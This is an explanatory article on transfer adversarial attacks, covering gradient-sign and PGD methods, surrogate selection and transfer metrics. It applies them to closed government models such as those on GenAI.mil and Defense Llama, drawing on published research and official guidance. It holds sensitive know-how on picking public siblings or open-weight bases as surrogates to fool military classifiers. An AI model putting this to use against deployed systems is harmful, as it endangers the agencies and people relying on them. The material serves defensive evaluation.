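# Transfer of Adversarial Attacks to Government AI Models That Are Not Public

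## What a transfer attack is and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a photograph of a lorry with faint noise added still looks like a lorry to a person, but the model labels it as something else. An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even one the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer, and an attack that relies on it is a transfer attack. Governments keep many of their models closed to outsiders, and transfer is the main way left to use adversarial examples against a model that outsiders cannot inspect or query.

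Suppose an agency uses an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, to sort overhead photographs by the type of vehicle in them. The classifier learned from labelled pictures by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels were mostly correct. Outsiders cannot obtain the parameters or submit pictures to see how the classifier labels them. However, one outsider has downloaded a public model that also recognises vehicles, which she can inspect and run as often as she likes. She alters a photograph until the public model mislabels it, then arranges for the altered photograph to reach the agency. The agency's classifier is the target model (some papers say "victim"), and the public model is her surrogate.

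If an attacker could change a photograph of a lorry without limit, she could replace it with a picture of a tree, and the test would be pointless. Experimenters therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. For images, this is usually a cap on the change to each pixel. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 (written 8/255 in papers) lets each pixel become at most 8 steps lighter or darker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's power by the set of allowed changes, chosen so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. It leaves better measures of visual similarity to future work. The per-pixel cap is a convenient approximation. Rotating a photograph exceeds it, for example, though a person would still recognise what the photograph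 shows.

### How an attacker computes the change

The quickest method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters and x′ is the altered picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in whichever direction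 raises the loss. If ε is 8, a pixel of value 100 becomes 108 or 92. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, gave to a photograph by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

A single step assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same across the whole allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

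xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that a step carries beyond the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the run several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

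In a transfer attack, the θ in both formulas belongs to the surrogate. The outsider can do all of this on her own computer because neither formula uses the target's parameters. Each step raises the surrogate's loss, but it raises the target's loss only to the extent that the two models respond alike to small changes. A long search can end up fitting the surrogate's quirks. Much of the later literature tries to prevent this, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) catalogues dozens of methods. One method randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, which markedly improves transfer but slightly lowers success on the surrogate.

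Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were surprised to find that adversarial examples carry over between networks at all. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small neural networks on each. Examples made for one network fooled a network of a different shape trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network of the same shape trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Those networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. Raising the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where ink runs from 0 to 1, increased the two rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues supplied the one-step formula and an explanation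 based on how nearly linear such networks are. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the tests to older kinds of classifier, again on MNIST. More than 94% of examples carried over between logistic regression models that were each trained on a separate 10,000 digits, compared with at least 49% between neural networks. Examples also crossed from one kind of model to another, but the rates varied widely. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of those made for logistic regression, while the neural network never misclassified more than 38.27% from any source.

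Szegedy and colleagues reported a transfer rate of 5.9%, and Papernot and colleagues reported 49%, both for neural networks trained on separate sets of MNIST digits. Differences in design and training will account for some of the gap, but the size of the allowed change is also a likely cause, since the later experiment let each pixel change by up to 0.3 of the full range. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker could change the input.

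### What the outsider needs, and what secrecy removes

Papers use "black-box" for any attack made without the target's parameters, so the term covers attackers in very different positions. It helps to distinguish them by what they can access.

| What the outsider has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The target's parameters | A white-box attack: the gradient comes from the target itself, so gradient-sign and PGD apply to it directly |
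| Answers to queries | A query attack: send inputs, read the answers, adjust. The answers can also serve to train a surrogate |
| The target's training data, or data much like it | A transfer attack from a surrogate trained on that data |
| The target's architecture (the type, number and size of its layers) | A transfer attack from a surrogate of the same design |
| Nothing beyond a general idea of the task | A transfer attack from whatever public model does something similar |

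An outsider may have several of these at once, and having both the architecture and the training data makes for a better surrogate than having either alone. Query access also varies. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Suya, Suri and colleagues, distinguishes between services that return only a label, those that return confidence scores for the few likeliest labels, and those that return a score for every label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, covers black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings. Vassilev, who co-wrote it, lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, separately from the attacker's knowledge. This distinction matters in practice for an agency because secrecy limits what outsiders know, while query controls limit what they can do.

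An agency that keeps its model's parameters private prevents white-box attacks unless the parameters are stolen or leaked. If it also keeps the model's answers in-house, it prevents query attacks, which learn only from those answers. An outsider's photograph may still reach the classifier, but the outsider won't see the label. Suya and colleagues give the similar example of a malware writer who must get a file past a victim's scanner without being able to query it, and they call this the most challenging setting for an attacker. Rate limits, query fees and the attacker's fear of drawing attention only reduce the number of attempts. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues needed only the labels from a hosted service to train a usable surrogate.

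These measures don't affect the surrogate on the outsider's own machine. The agency can also hide its training data and architecture, which will probably make her surrogate less similar to its model, but it cannot stop anyone from building a model for a similar task. She still has to find out whether her surrogate is similar enough for the attack to transfer.

A transfer attack usually does less damage than a white-box attack on the same model. Mądry and colleagues measured both on defended models, which they had hardened by training them on adversarial examples (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the strongest white-box attacks cut their network's accuracy to 46%, while under transfer attacks it stayed above 64%. On MNIST the figures were 89% and 95%. An agency therefore gains some protection by keeping its model private, though the measured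 gain depends on which surrogates the testers used.

### Transfer success rate and accuracy drop

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. Gu and colleagues write it as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The accuracy drop is the target's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on attacked inputs, in percentage points. The two measures can differ widely for the same attack.

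In a made-up example, a tester takes 1,000 photographs that the surrogate labels correctly and makes an altered copy of each within the same budget. Half of the copies fool the surrogate.

| Altered copies | Number | Target wrong on the clean originals | Target wrong on the altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the surrogate | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Did not fool the surrogate | 500 | 100 | 100 |
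| All | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |

The target gets 300 of the 500 copies that fooled the surrogate wrong, a transfer success rate of 60%. Its accuracy across all the copies falls from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 points, which would be larger without the copies that failed on the surrogate. The success rate includes 100 photographs that the target would have got wrong without an attack, assuming it also gets their altered copies wrong. A careful tester excludes these and gets 200 out of 400, or 50%. A sensible outside attacker would send only the 500 copies that fooled the surrogate, and on those the target's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. The 50% figure is the better measure of the risk from a single altered photograph. For a stream of them, the drop in accuracy is more useful, but its size depends on which copies the tester counted.

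Published papers measure transfer in different ways. Gu and colleagues' own glossary defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, without reference to the surrogate, so it differs from Q/P. The formal definition in Papernot and colleagues' 2016 paper counts every input for which the target's label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports the target's accuracy on attacked images, which averages 32.88% when ordinarily trained surrogates attack ordinarily trained targets. Calculating the drop in accuracy also requires the same targets' accuracy on clean images. Szegedy and colleagues also report the error from random noise of equal size, a practice that deserves wider use because it separates the effect of the attack from the effect of degrading the image.

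### Any wrong label, or a particular one

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as making the agency's classifier label a missile launcher as a bus. Untargeted attacks usually succeed more often, partly because more outcomes count as success. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, 999 outcomes count for the untargeted attacker and only one for the targeted attacker. A change that moves a picture out of its correct class on the surrogate will often do so on the target as well, but the two models may divide the other classes differently, so the picture can end up in a different class on each. A targeted attack also requires the attacker's chosen label, or a near equivalent, to exist in both models.

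*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared untargeted and targeted attacks on large image models. Untargeted examples transferred readily. Targeted examples made with the methods then available rarely caused the attacked model to give the chosen label. They had a high success rate only when the experimenters made each example on several surrogates at once, which favours changes that work on all of them.

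An early experiment showed that models often make the same mistakes, but it left open whether an attacker can choose the mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made untargeted examples on a deep network and passed them to a much simpler classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label in 84.6% of cases. However, the experiment used MNIST, which has only ten labels, and nobody had chosen the wrong label in advance. When a model has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A scanner that answers "malicious" or "harmless" has only one possible wrong answer for each input, so a low targeted rate from a 1,000-label test should not reassure its owner.

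### How evaluations mislead

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers published up to 2023 and sorted them by four assumptions about the attacker: whether the attacker can query the target, how much information each response gives, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Resemblance can be none, partial or complete, and it covers both images and labels. It counts as complete if the attacker's data is a fresh sample from the same source, even if the files are different.

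For judging closed models, the most useful observation from Suya and colleagues is that an attacker with no data of her own gains overlap with the target's training data if she downloads a public model that learned from the same pictures. They therefore classify such an attack by the data behind the surrogate, and by that measure the most heavily studied setting is one of complete overlap. In the benchmark of Awad and colleagues, for example, the surrogates and targets are all classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. High success there is good evidence about an agency that trained on public pictures or built its classifier on a public model, but much weaker evidence about an agency that trained on its own pictures.

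In their survey, Suya and colleagues found no published attack that assumes the attacker has plenty of data but that it overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target model's training data. They think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can gather somewhat similar pictures from the internet but few can sample from a private collection. They also cite earlier work in which removing the overlap greatly reduced attack success.

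Other testing habits make attacks look weaker than they are. Testers usually run every method for the same number of steps, commonly 10 for untargeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues used 40 as the reference point for targeted ones. When they ran the attacks for longer, one targeted method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. A real attacker can keep going if more computing time helps, so Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing methods by time spent. Comparisons are also unfair when only one method can use surrogate models. One published query attack used surrogates and beat an older method that had none. When Suya and colleagues gave the older method the same surrogates, it needed 117 queries on average, while the newer one needed 1,242.

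Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. Against ordinary models with a perturbation budget of 16/255, almost every untargeted attack succeeds nearly all the time. When the budget was halved to 8/255, some attacks' success rates fell below 60%, and against an adversarially trained target the best and worst methods were about 30 percentage points apart. The analysis covers only image classifiers, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how far its findings apply to other areas, such as malware detection.

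An outside attacker who gets no answers back from the agency's model has to decide when to stop optimizing without seeing how well the attack works on that model. In Suya and colleagues' runs, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and climbing, so an attacker who stopped at that point would stop too soon. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogate kept rising to the end. A tester can see the target's curve and report its highest point, but Suya and colleagues found nothing measurable on the surrogate that would reliably show an attacker where that point is.

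## Which government models are closed, and what about them is public

An outsider who can neither inspect nor query a government model has to choose a surrogate, and the more she can learn about the model, the better she can choose. How much she can learn depends largely on how the government obtained it. An agency may train a model itself on restricted data. It may privately fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters. It may run a commercial model on a government network while the developer sells a closely related model, or sibling, to the public. Or it may buy a finished product that has models built into it.

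In all four cases, outsiders do not have the parameters of the model in use and normally cannot query it. What they can still learn about it varies a good deal.

| How the government got the model | Architecture | Base model or public sibling | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in-house on restricted data | Seldom announced; government laboratories' research papers give hints | Possibly none | Restricted, but government bodies have released data of the same kind |
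| Fine-tuned from an open-weight base | Published with the base | The base itself, parameters included, for anyone who knows its name | A general description for the base; nothing for the fine-tuning |
| Commercial model on a government network | The name of the model family and few design details | A sibling that anyone can query, usually with secret parameters | A general description at most |
| Vendor product bought under contract | Whatever the vendor chooses to disclose | Sometimes named by the vendor or one of its suppliers | Usually nothing |

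### Commercial models on government networks

The best-documented example is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) access to commercial models on their work computers. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) presented Gemini as the first of several models in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). By the end of August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. Fortune (2026) reported these figures when the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT Mil and Grok. All three models were available by the time the Air Force's Personnel Center published *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

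The War Department and its suppliers have disclosed which families these models belong to. The department's release on its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI describes the incoming systems as "based on the Grok family of models". The government versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have the same names as the public versions. Outsiders therefore know which public service is most similar to each closed one.

An attacker does not know how similar the government's Gemini is to the public one. The Air Force article calls the Gemini on GenAI.mil a "special version". If Google runs the same parameters with different settings and filters, an altered picture that fools the public service would probably fool the government's copy too, at least where the filters don't catch it. If Google fine-tuned the model for the department, the two would differ by an unknown amount. The government's copy might also be an older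 release, though the department's leadership is pushing to keep any lag short. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the department's programme managers, lists a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" among the directives in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The name implies that the department's models should trail the newest commercial ones by no more than about a month. That is sensible procurement, but it also keeps the closed model close to one the public can use.

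Anyone can query Gemini or ChatGPT, the public counterparts of these models, but Google and OpenAI keep the parameters secret, so an outsider cannot compute the gradients that the standard attacks need. An attacker would have to attack these public models through queries or use a more distantly related model with public parameters as a surrogate. Google publishes the parameters of Gemma, a family of smaller models that it says it built with the same research and technology as Gemini, and OpenAI released the parameters of two text models in August 2025. How closely any of these models resembles the systems on GenAI.mil is not public.

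Most research on transfer concerns image classifiers. People mainly use GenAI.mil as a chatbot, but Hegseth said at the launch that staff could also use Gemini to "analyze video or imagery", according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). Outsiders cannot log in, but material they made reaches the model whenever an employee uploads it.

The number of users also weakens the assumption that nobody hostile can query the model. With 1.7 million accounts, one dishonest employee or stolen login would be enough to turn a transfer attack into a query attack, though probably a slow one on a platform that keeps logs. The assumption is much safer for a model that a few dozen analysts use.

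Some commercial models run on more restricted networks. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025), Anthropic announced that it had built custom Claude models for national security agencies, that agencies "at the highest level" were already using them, and that only people working in classified environments had access. Their public counterparts are the ordinary Claude models. The word "custom" suggests more than a change of settings, but Anthropic did not say how it made the changes. The 2025 announcement also does not establish what runs on those networks now. The Air Force article lists three models on GenAI.mil, and Claude is not one of them.

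Announcement dates are a poor guide to when a model came into use. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that OpenAI was bringing ChatGPT to the platform, but at the end of August the department still described ChatGPT Mil as a future addition. Anyone trying to work out which version of a public model matches the government's would have to consider several months of releases.

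### Products bought from vendors

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir sells to the US military, combines data from many sensors on one screen and marks objects that software has detected in the imagery. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version for its operational command, and in May the US Department of Defense raised the ceiling of its contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Announcements like these give the supplier, price and purpose, but not which models detect the objects, who trained them or on what data.

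Suppliers sometimes disclose some of the missing details. When Anthropic announced its agreement with the department in 2025, it mentioned that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through partners such as Palantir. It did not name the product, so this does not prove that Claude is in Maven. It does show how a vendor's product can contain a commercial model with a public sibling, alongside detectors that the vendor or the agency trained. An outsider may know a lot about one model in such a product, such as a language model that summarises reports, and nothing about the others, such as a detector that finds vehicles in images, which could be entirely private.

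An agency that uses a closed model may know little more about it than the public does. In guidance published jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials from their suppliers, and to prefer models whose bill lists the sources of training data and the known limitations. Vendors presumably don't supply this list routinely, or the advice would be unnecessary. Without it, an agency cannot tell whether its product is built on a public base model, so it cannot judge how good a surrogate an outsider could get.

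### Private versions of open-weight models

Defense Llama is a clear example of a defence model with an open-weight base. Scale AI announced it in November 2024, after fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine and related material, and offered it only inside controlled government environments. Outsiders can download Llama 3, run it and compute its gradients, which they cannot do with Gemini or ChatGPT. Only the fine-tuning is private, and experiments are needed to determine how much protection it gives.

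Government models adapted from public ones are probably more common than the public record shows. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a team that needs an image classifier will often adapt a public one to its own images, usually without announcing it. An agency can also decline to name the base model it used, but there are few enough popular ones that an outsider has some chance of guessing it.

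US officials have given some attention to the risk that agencies cannot check the open-weight models they download. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance in 2026 on how federal agencies should use open-source software. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open-source work, told CyberScoop that she valued its recommendations on the risks of running "unverifiable" open-weight models on sensitive networks. This risk is separate from attack transfer, because an outsider can start from the same base model as the agency even if that model passes every check.

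### Models trained in-house on restricted data

Outsiders have the least information about models that agencies train themselves, because no supplier advertises them and the agencies have little reason to describe them. The public information is mostly about spending. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US military and intelligence services, invited bids for about $700 million of data labelling, the work of marking up pictures so that computer-vision models can learn from them. This shows that the agency trains on a very large labelled collection of its own, but both the collection and the models are restricted.

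The attacker does know roughly what the task is, and government bodies have released labelled data for similar tasks. Two of these datasets appear often in research on military sensing.

xView is a set of satellite photographs that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released in 2018 together with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies. The two bodies published it for an open competition, to draw outside researchers to the problem of finding objects in overhead pictures. It covers more than 1,400 square kilometres at a resolution of 30 centimetres, with boxes drawn around about a million objects in 60 classes. The pictures come from a commercial satellite, and the classes are mostly civilian: cars, lorries, buildings, aircraft, ships and construction machinery.

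MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of radar images of military vehicles from the mid-1990s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the programme. Sandia National Laboratories collected the images from the air with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes gathered along a flight path. The resolution is about 30 centimetres. Most researchers use a subset with ten classes, nearly all Soviet designs, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a mobile anti-aircraft gun and a lorry.

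An outsider can't tell from either release whether any model in service was trained on it. If an agency started with xView and added its own pictures, a surrogate trained on xView would share part of the target's training data. If the agency used only its own pictures, the two sets of training data would have the same subject but little else in common. Either way, the overlap would be partial at most, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for that case by someone with plenty of data.

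Experiments that use only one of these collections have the opposite problem, because their training and test images are too similar. Researchers commonly train on MSTAR images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on those taken at 15 degrees, which show largely the same vehicles, from the same sensor, at the same site. A high transfer rate between two models trained on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a classifier trained on recent operational radar images.

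### What official guidance says about keeping details confidential

Officials tell agencies to protect their models' parameters, mostly to prevent theft. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends storing parameters in an isolated enclave, encrypting them, and requiring two people to act together to reach them. The agencies want this protection because parameters are the product of costly computing, sensitive training data and years of engineering. They also recommend that a model's interface return no more data than the task requires, to hinder anyone trying to reconstruct the training data from the answers.

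Several of these measures help against white-box and query attacks too. The agencies also recommend alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, which include query attacks, and suggest watching for frequent or repetitive inputs. The document does not mention transfer. A transfer attack would probably not set off these alerts, since the agency may receive one altered picture among thousands of ordinary ones.

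The advice is also only for organisations that run an externally developed system on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies exclude organisations that only use a system somebody else runs, in which case the vendor is responsible for protecting the parameters.

*AI Data Security* (2025), a follow-up from the NSA and its partners, focuses on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously altered training data, and gradual change in the data a model sees. The agencies also advise giving a model's output the same classification as its input. This is relevant to adversarial examples because it would hide a classified system's labels from anyone hoping to learn from them. The agencies ask developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) to vouch for their training data.

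The Australian Cyber Security Centre says more about adversarial inputs in the 2026 version of its guidance. It lists evasion attacks, its term for inputs built to get past a model, and recommends adversarial training and monitoring of inputs and outputs, but it does not discuss transfer. It is also more optimistic about adversarial training than the evidence supports. The Centre suggests that adversarial training can improve a model's overall performance, whereas NIST warns that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

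NIST is the exception, with a short section on transfer in its 2025 taxonomy. The taxonomy also counts the leak of a model's parameters or architecture as a privacy attack in its own right. It names three classes of defence against adversarial examples that have held up, which are adversarial training, randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer) and formal verification (a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters the label). It does not include keeping the model secret. NIST explains that researchers study attackers with full knowledge to test a system against the worst case, and it reports that many defences looked sound against weak attackers and then fell to stronger ones. An agency that followed this reasoning would test its model as though the parameters had leaked and treat secrecy as extra protection.

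This guidance contains no instruction to hide the name of a base model or to consider what a related public model reveals. Individual system owners may have to decide. In its guide to AI cybersecurity risk, the Department of Defense asks owners to set their own security objectives as early as possible, because AI systems have different missions. The bill of materials that the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends need not conflict with secrecy, since the vendor gives it to the buyer, who can keep it private. Publishing it would spare an outsider most of the guesswork.

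### What is not public

The public documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to match a surrogate to a target. They do not show which release of Gemini, Grok or ChatGPT runs on GenAI.mil on a given day, or whether its parameters are the same as the public version's. They also do not show which commands use which models, for which decisions, or which detectors run inside a product like Maven. For models trained in-house, outsiders often do not know whether a particular model exists.

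Little is also public about how these models were tested. In its announcements about GenAI.mil, the department emphasises that the models have cleared Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop describes as the highest authorisation for environments that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. It certifies the cloud environment that holds the data, so a model could run in a secure environment and still mislabel an altered photograph. Anthropic stated that its Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but did not give results for altered inputs.

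More testing may be coming. Courtney notes that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 sets binding requirements for AI cybersecurity frameworks and assessment teams. It is unclear whether those teams will try transfer attacks, and the department could well classify the results if they do. For now, outsiders have to judge the risk to these models from experiments on models that researchers could examine.

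## Theory: why attacks transfer and when they should not

Experiments on public models are a guide to a closed one only if the analyst knows which similarities between two models make an attack transfer. The analyst can work this out by hand for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the agency's classifier and the outsider's surrogate are both linear, each input has only three numbers, and a score above zero means "lorry". The outsider may change each number by at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1) and wants to push a lorry's score below zero.

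| | First number | Second number | Third number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's weights | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | |
| Target's weights | 0.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 | |
| Change made with the surrogate | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Effect on the target's score | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Best white-box change | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Effect on the target's score | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.27 |

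The attacker moves each number in whichever direction lowers the surrogate's score. This lowers the surrogate's score by 0.35 but the target's by only 0.19. The two models give the third number weights of opposite sign, so her change to it slightly raises the target's score. An attacker who knew the target's weights would move the third number the other way and lower the target's score by 0.27.

Whether an attack succeeds on a given lorry depends on the lorry's margin, which is how far the target's score for it lies above zero. Both attacks succeed on a lorry with a margin of 0.15, but only the white-box attack succeeds on one with a margin of 0.20. The outsider can make up for an imperfect surrogate by changing the input more. With a budget of 0.11, her attack lowers the target's score by 0.209, which is enough for the second lorry too.

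### Gradient alignment

A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough change its loss behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to estimate how far a transfer attack raises the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · cos θ

Δℓ is the rise in the target's loss, ‖∇ₓℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. The formula applies when the budget caps the overall length of the change to the input, not the change to each pixel. The cosine of θ measures gradient alignment. When it is 1, the two gradients point the same way, and the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. When it is 0, the gradients are perpendicular, and the attack has no effect on the target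 under this approximation. When it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the correct label.

The surrogate's and target's weights in the example have a cosine of 0.90, so under a cap on the perturbation's length the transfer attack would have 90% of the white-box effect. Under the cap on each number it has only 70% (0.19 out of 0.27), because the sign function changes the third number as much as the others, although the surrogate gives it the smallest weight.

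Demontis and colleagues draw three factors from this analysis. One is the size of the target's gradient, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. If small changes to a picture barely move the target's loss, an attack built on even a perfectly aligned surrogate can't do much within the budget. The owner can shrink the gradient through regularisation, which penalises complicated fits during training. Another factor is alignment, which depends on both models.

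The variability of the surrogate's loss, which the formula leaves out, is how much the loss at a given input would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a different sample of the same data. A complicated surrogate has many small peaks in its loss that come from chance features of its training sample. An attack tends to climb the nearest peak, and the target's loss may have no peak there. This is one reason an attacker can reach 100% success on the surrogate and still do badly on the target.

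Demontis and colleagues tested the analysis on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. They trained a simple and a complex version of several kinds of classifier, using separate data for surrogates and targets. For each kind that can be attacked using gradients, the simple version was harder to attack and made a better surrogate. On the digits, when the gradients of the surrogate and target were better aligned, transferred attacks came closer to the error rate of white-box attacks.

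Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, were much easier to fool on the digits than on malware. Small changes to the digits fooled them because the trees compared single pixels with thresholds close to zero. One tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The malware attacks changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, so they did not affect most of the trees.

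All of these were small models that chose between two labels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tested large image classifiers and found that the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular, yet untargeted examples transferred readily between them. This seems to contradict the alignment account.

The number of dimensions may partly explain why attacks transfer between models whose gradients look almost unrelated. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 between the models' gradients would look like zero in a table but be far above chance. The required perturbation budget grows as one over the cosine, so an attacker with that alignment needs 20 times the white-box budget. That is feasible if the white-box budget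 is tiny, as it was when Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet. This estimate is crude for attacks that take many steps, because it uses only the gradient at the original picture.

Results from 2026 fit the alignment account better. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar changes even when their architectures differed, and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as a method designed for transfer. When a pair included an undefended model, the similarity was near zero and attacks transferred poorly.

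### How smoothness limits the error

The formula ignores the way the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from the original picture. Mathematicians call a loss β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. For an attack that moves straight along the surrogate's gradient, this puts a limit on the formula's error:

ε‖∇ₓℓ‖ cos θ − βε²/2 ≤ Δℓ ≤ ε‖∇ₓℓ‖ cos θ + βε²/2

In the example, the target's gradient has a length of about 1.75, so a budget of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.90 give an estimated rise of 0.157. If β is 2, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. If β is 20, it could be off by as much as 0.1, which makes it of little use.

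Yang and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on transfer that combine alignment with smoothness. The simple version above has two consequences for a defender. First, if the gradients are perpendicular and the target is smooth, the attack cannot raise the loss by more than βε²/2. This limit is tiny for a small budget but quadruples when the budget doubles, so low alignment guarantees little against an attacker who may change the picture a lot. Second, if the gradients are well aligned, smoothness helps the attacker, because the lower limit then guarantees that the loss will rise.

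Transfer also depends on the surrogate's smoothness. If its gradient changes direction sharply, an attack with many steps will end up far from its initial direction, and the cosine at the original picture will be of little use to the attacker. Many attack methods therefore look for flat regions of the surrogate's loss, where small further changes to the picture barely change the loss. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether this improves transfer.

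### Shared directions, and a case where transfer fails

An attacker need not follow the surrogate's gradient exactly. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that if she accepts a fraction α of the rise in loss that the gradient direction would give, she can choose among about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions. Accepting half the rise gives her four directions, and accepting a fifth gives her 25. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found a similar trade-off when the change to each pixel is capped.

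The more directions of change that fool each of two models, the more likely the models are to have some in common. Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions for two simple neural networks trained on MNIST. On average, 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, which scan small filters across the picture and are closer to real image classifiers, shared only about 2 of 15 directions, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. These tests allowed large changes, of length 5, equivalent to moving every pixel of a digit by about 18% of its full range.

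They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's label changes. In the adversarial direction, the average distance from a digit to the surrogate's boundary was 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who pushes a digit slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. When the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still well within the budget.

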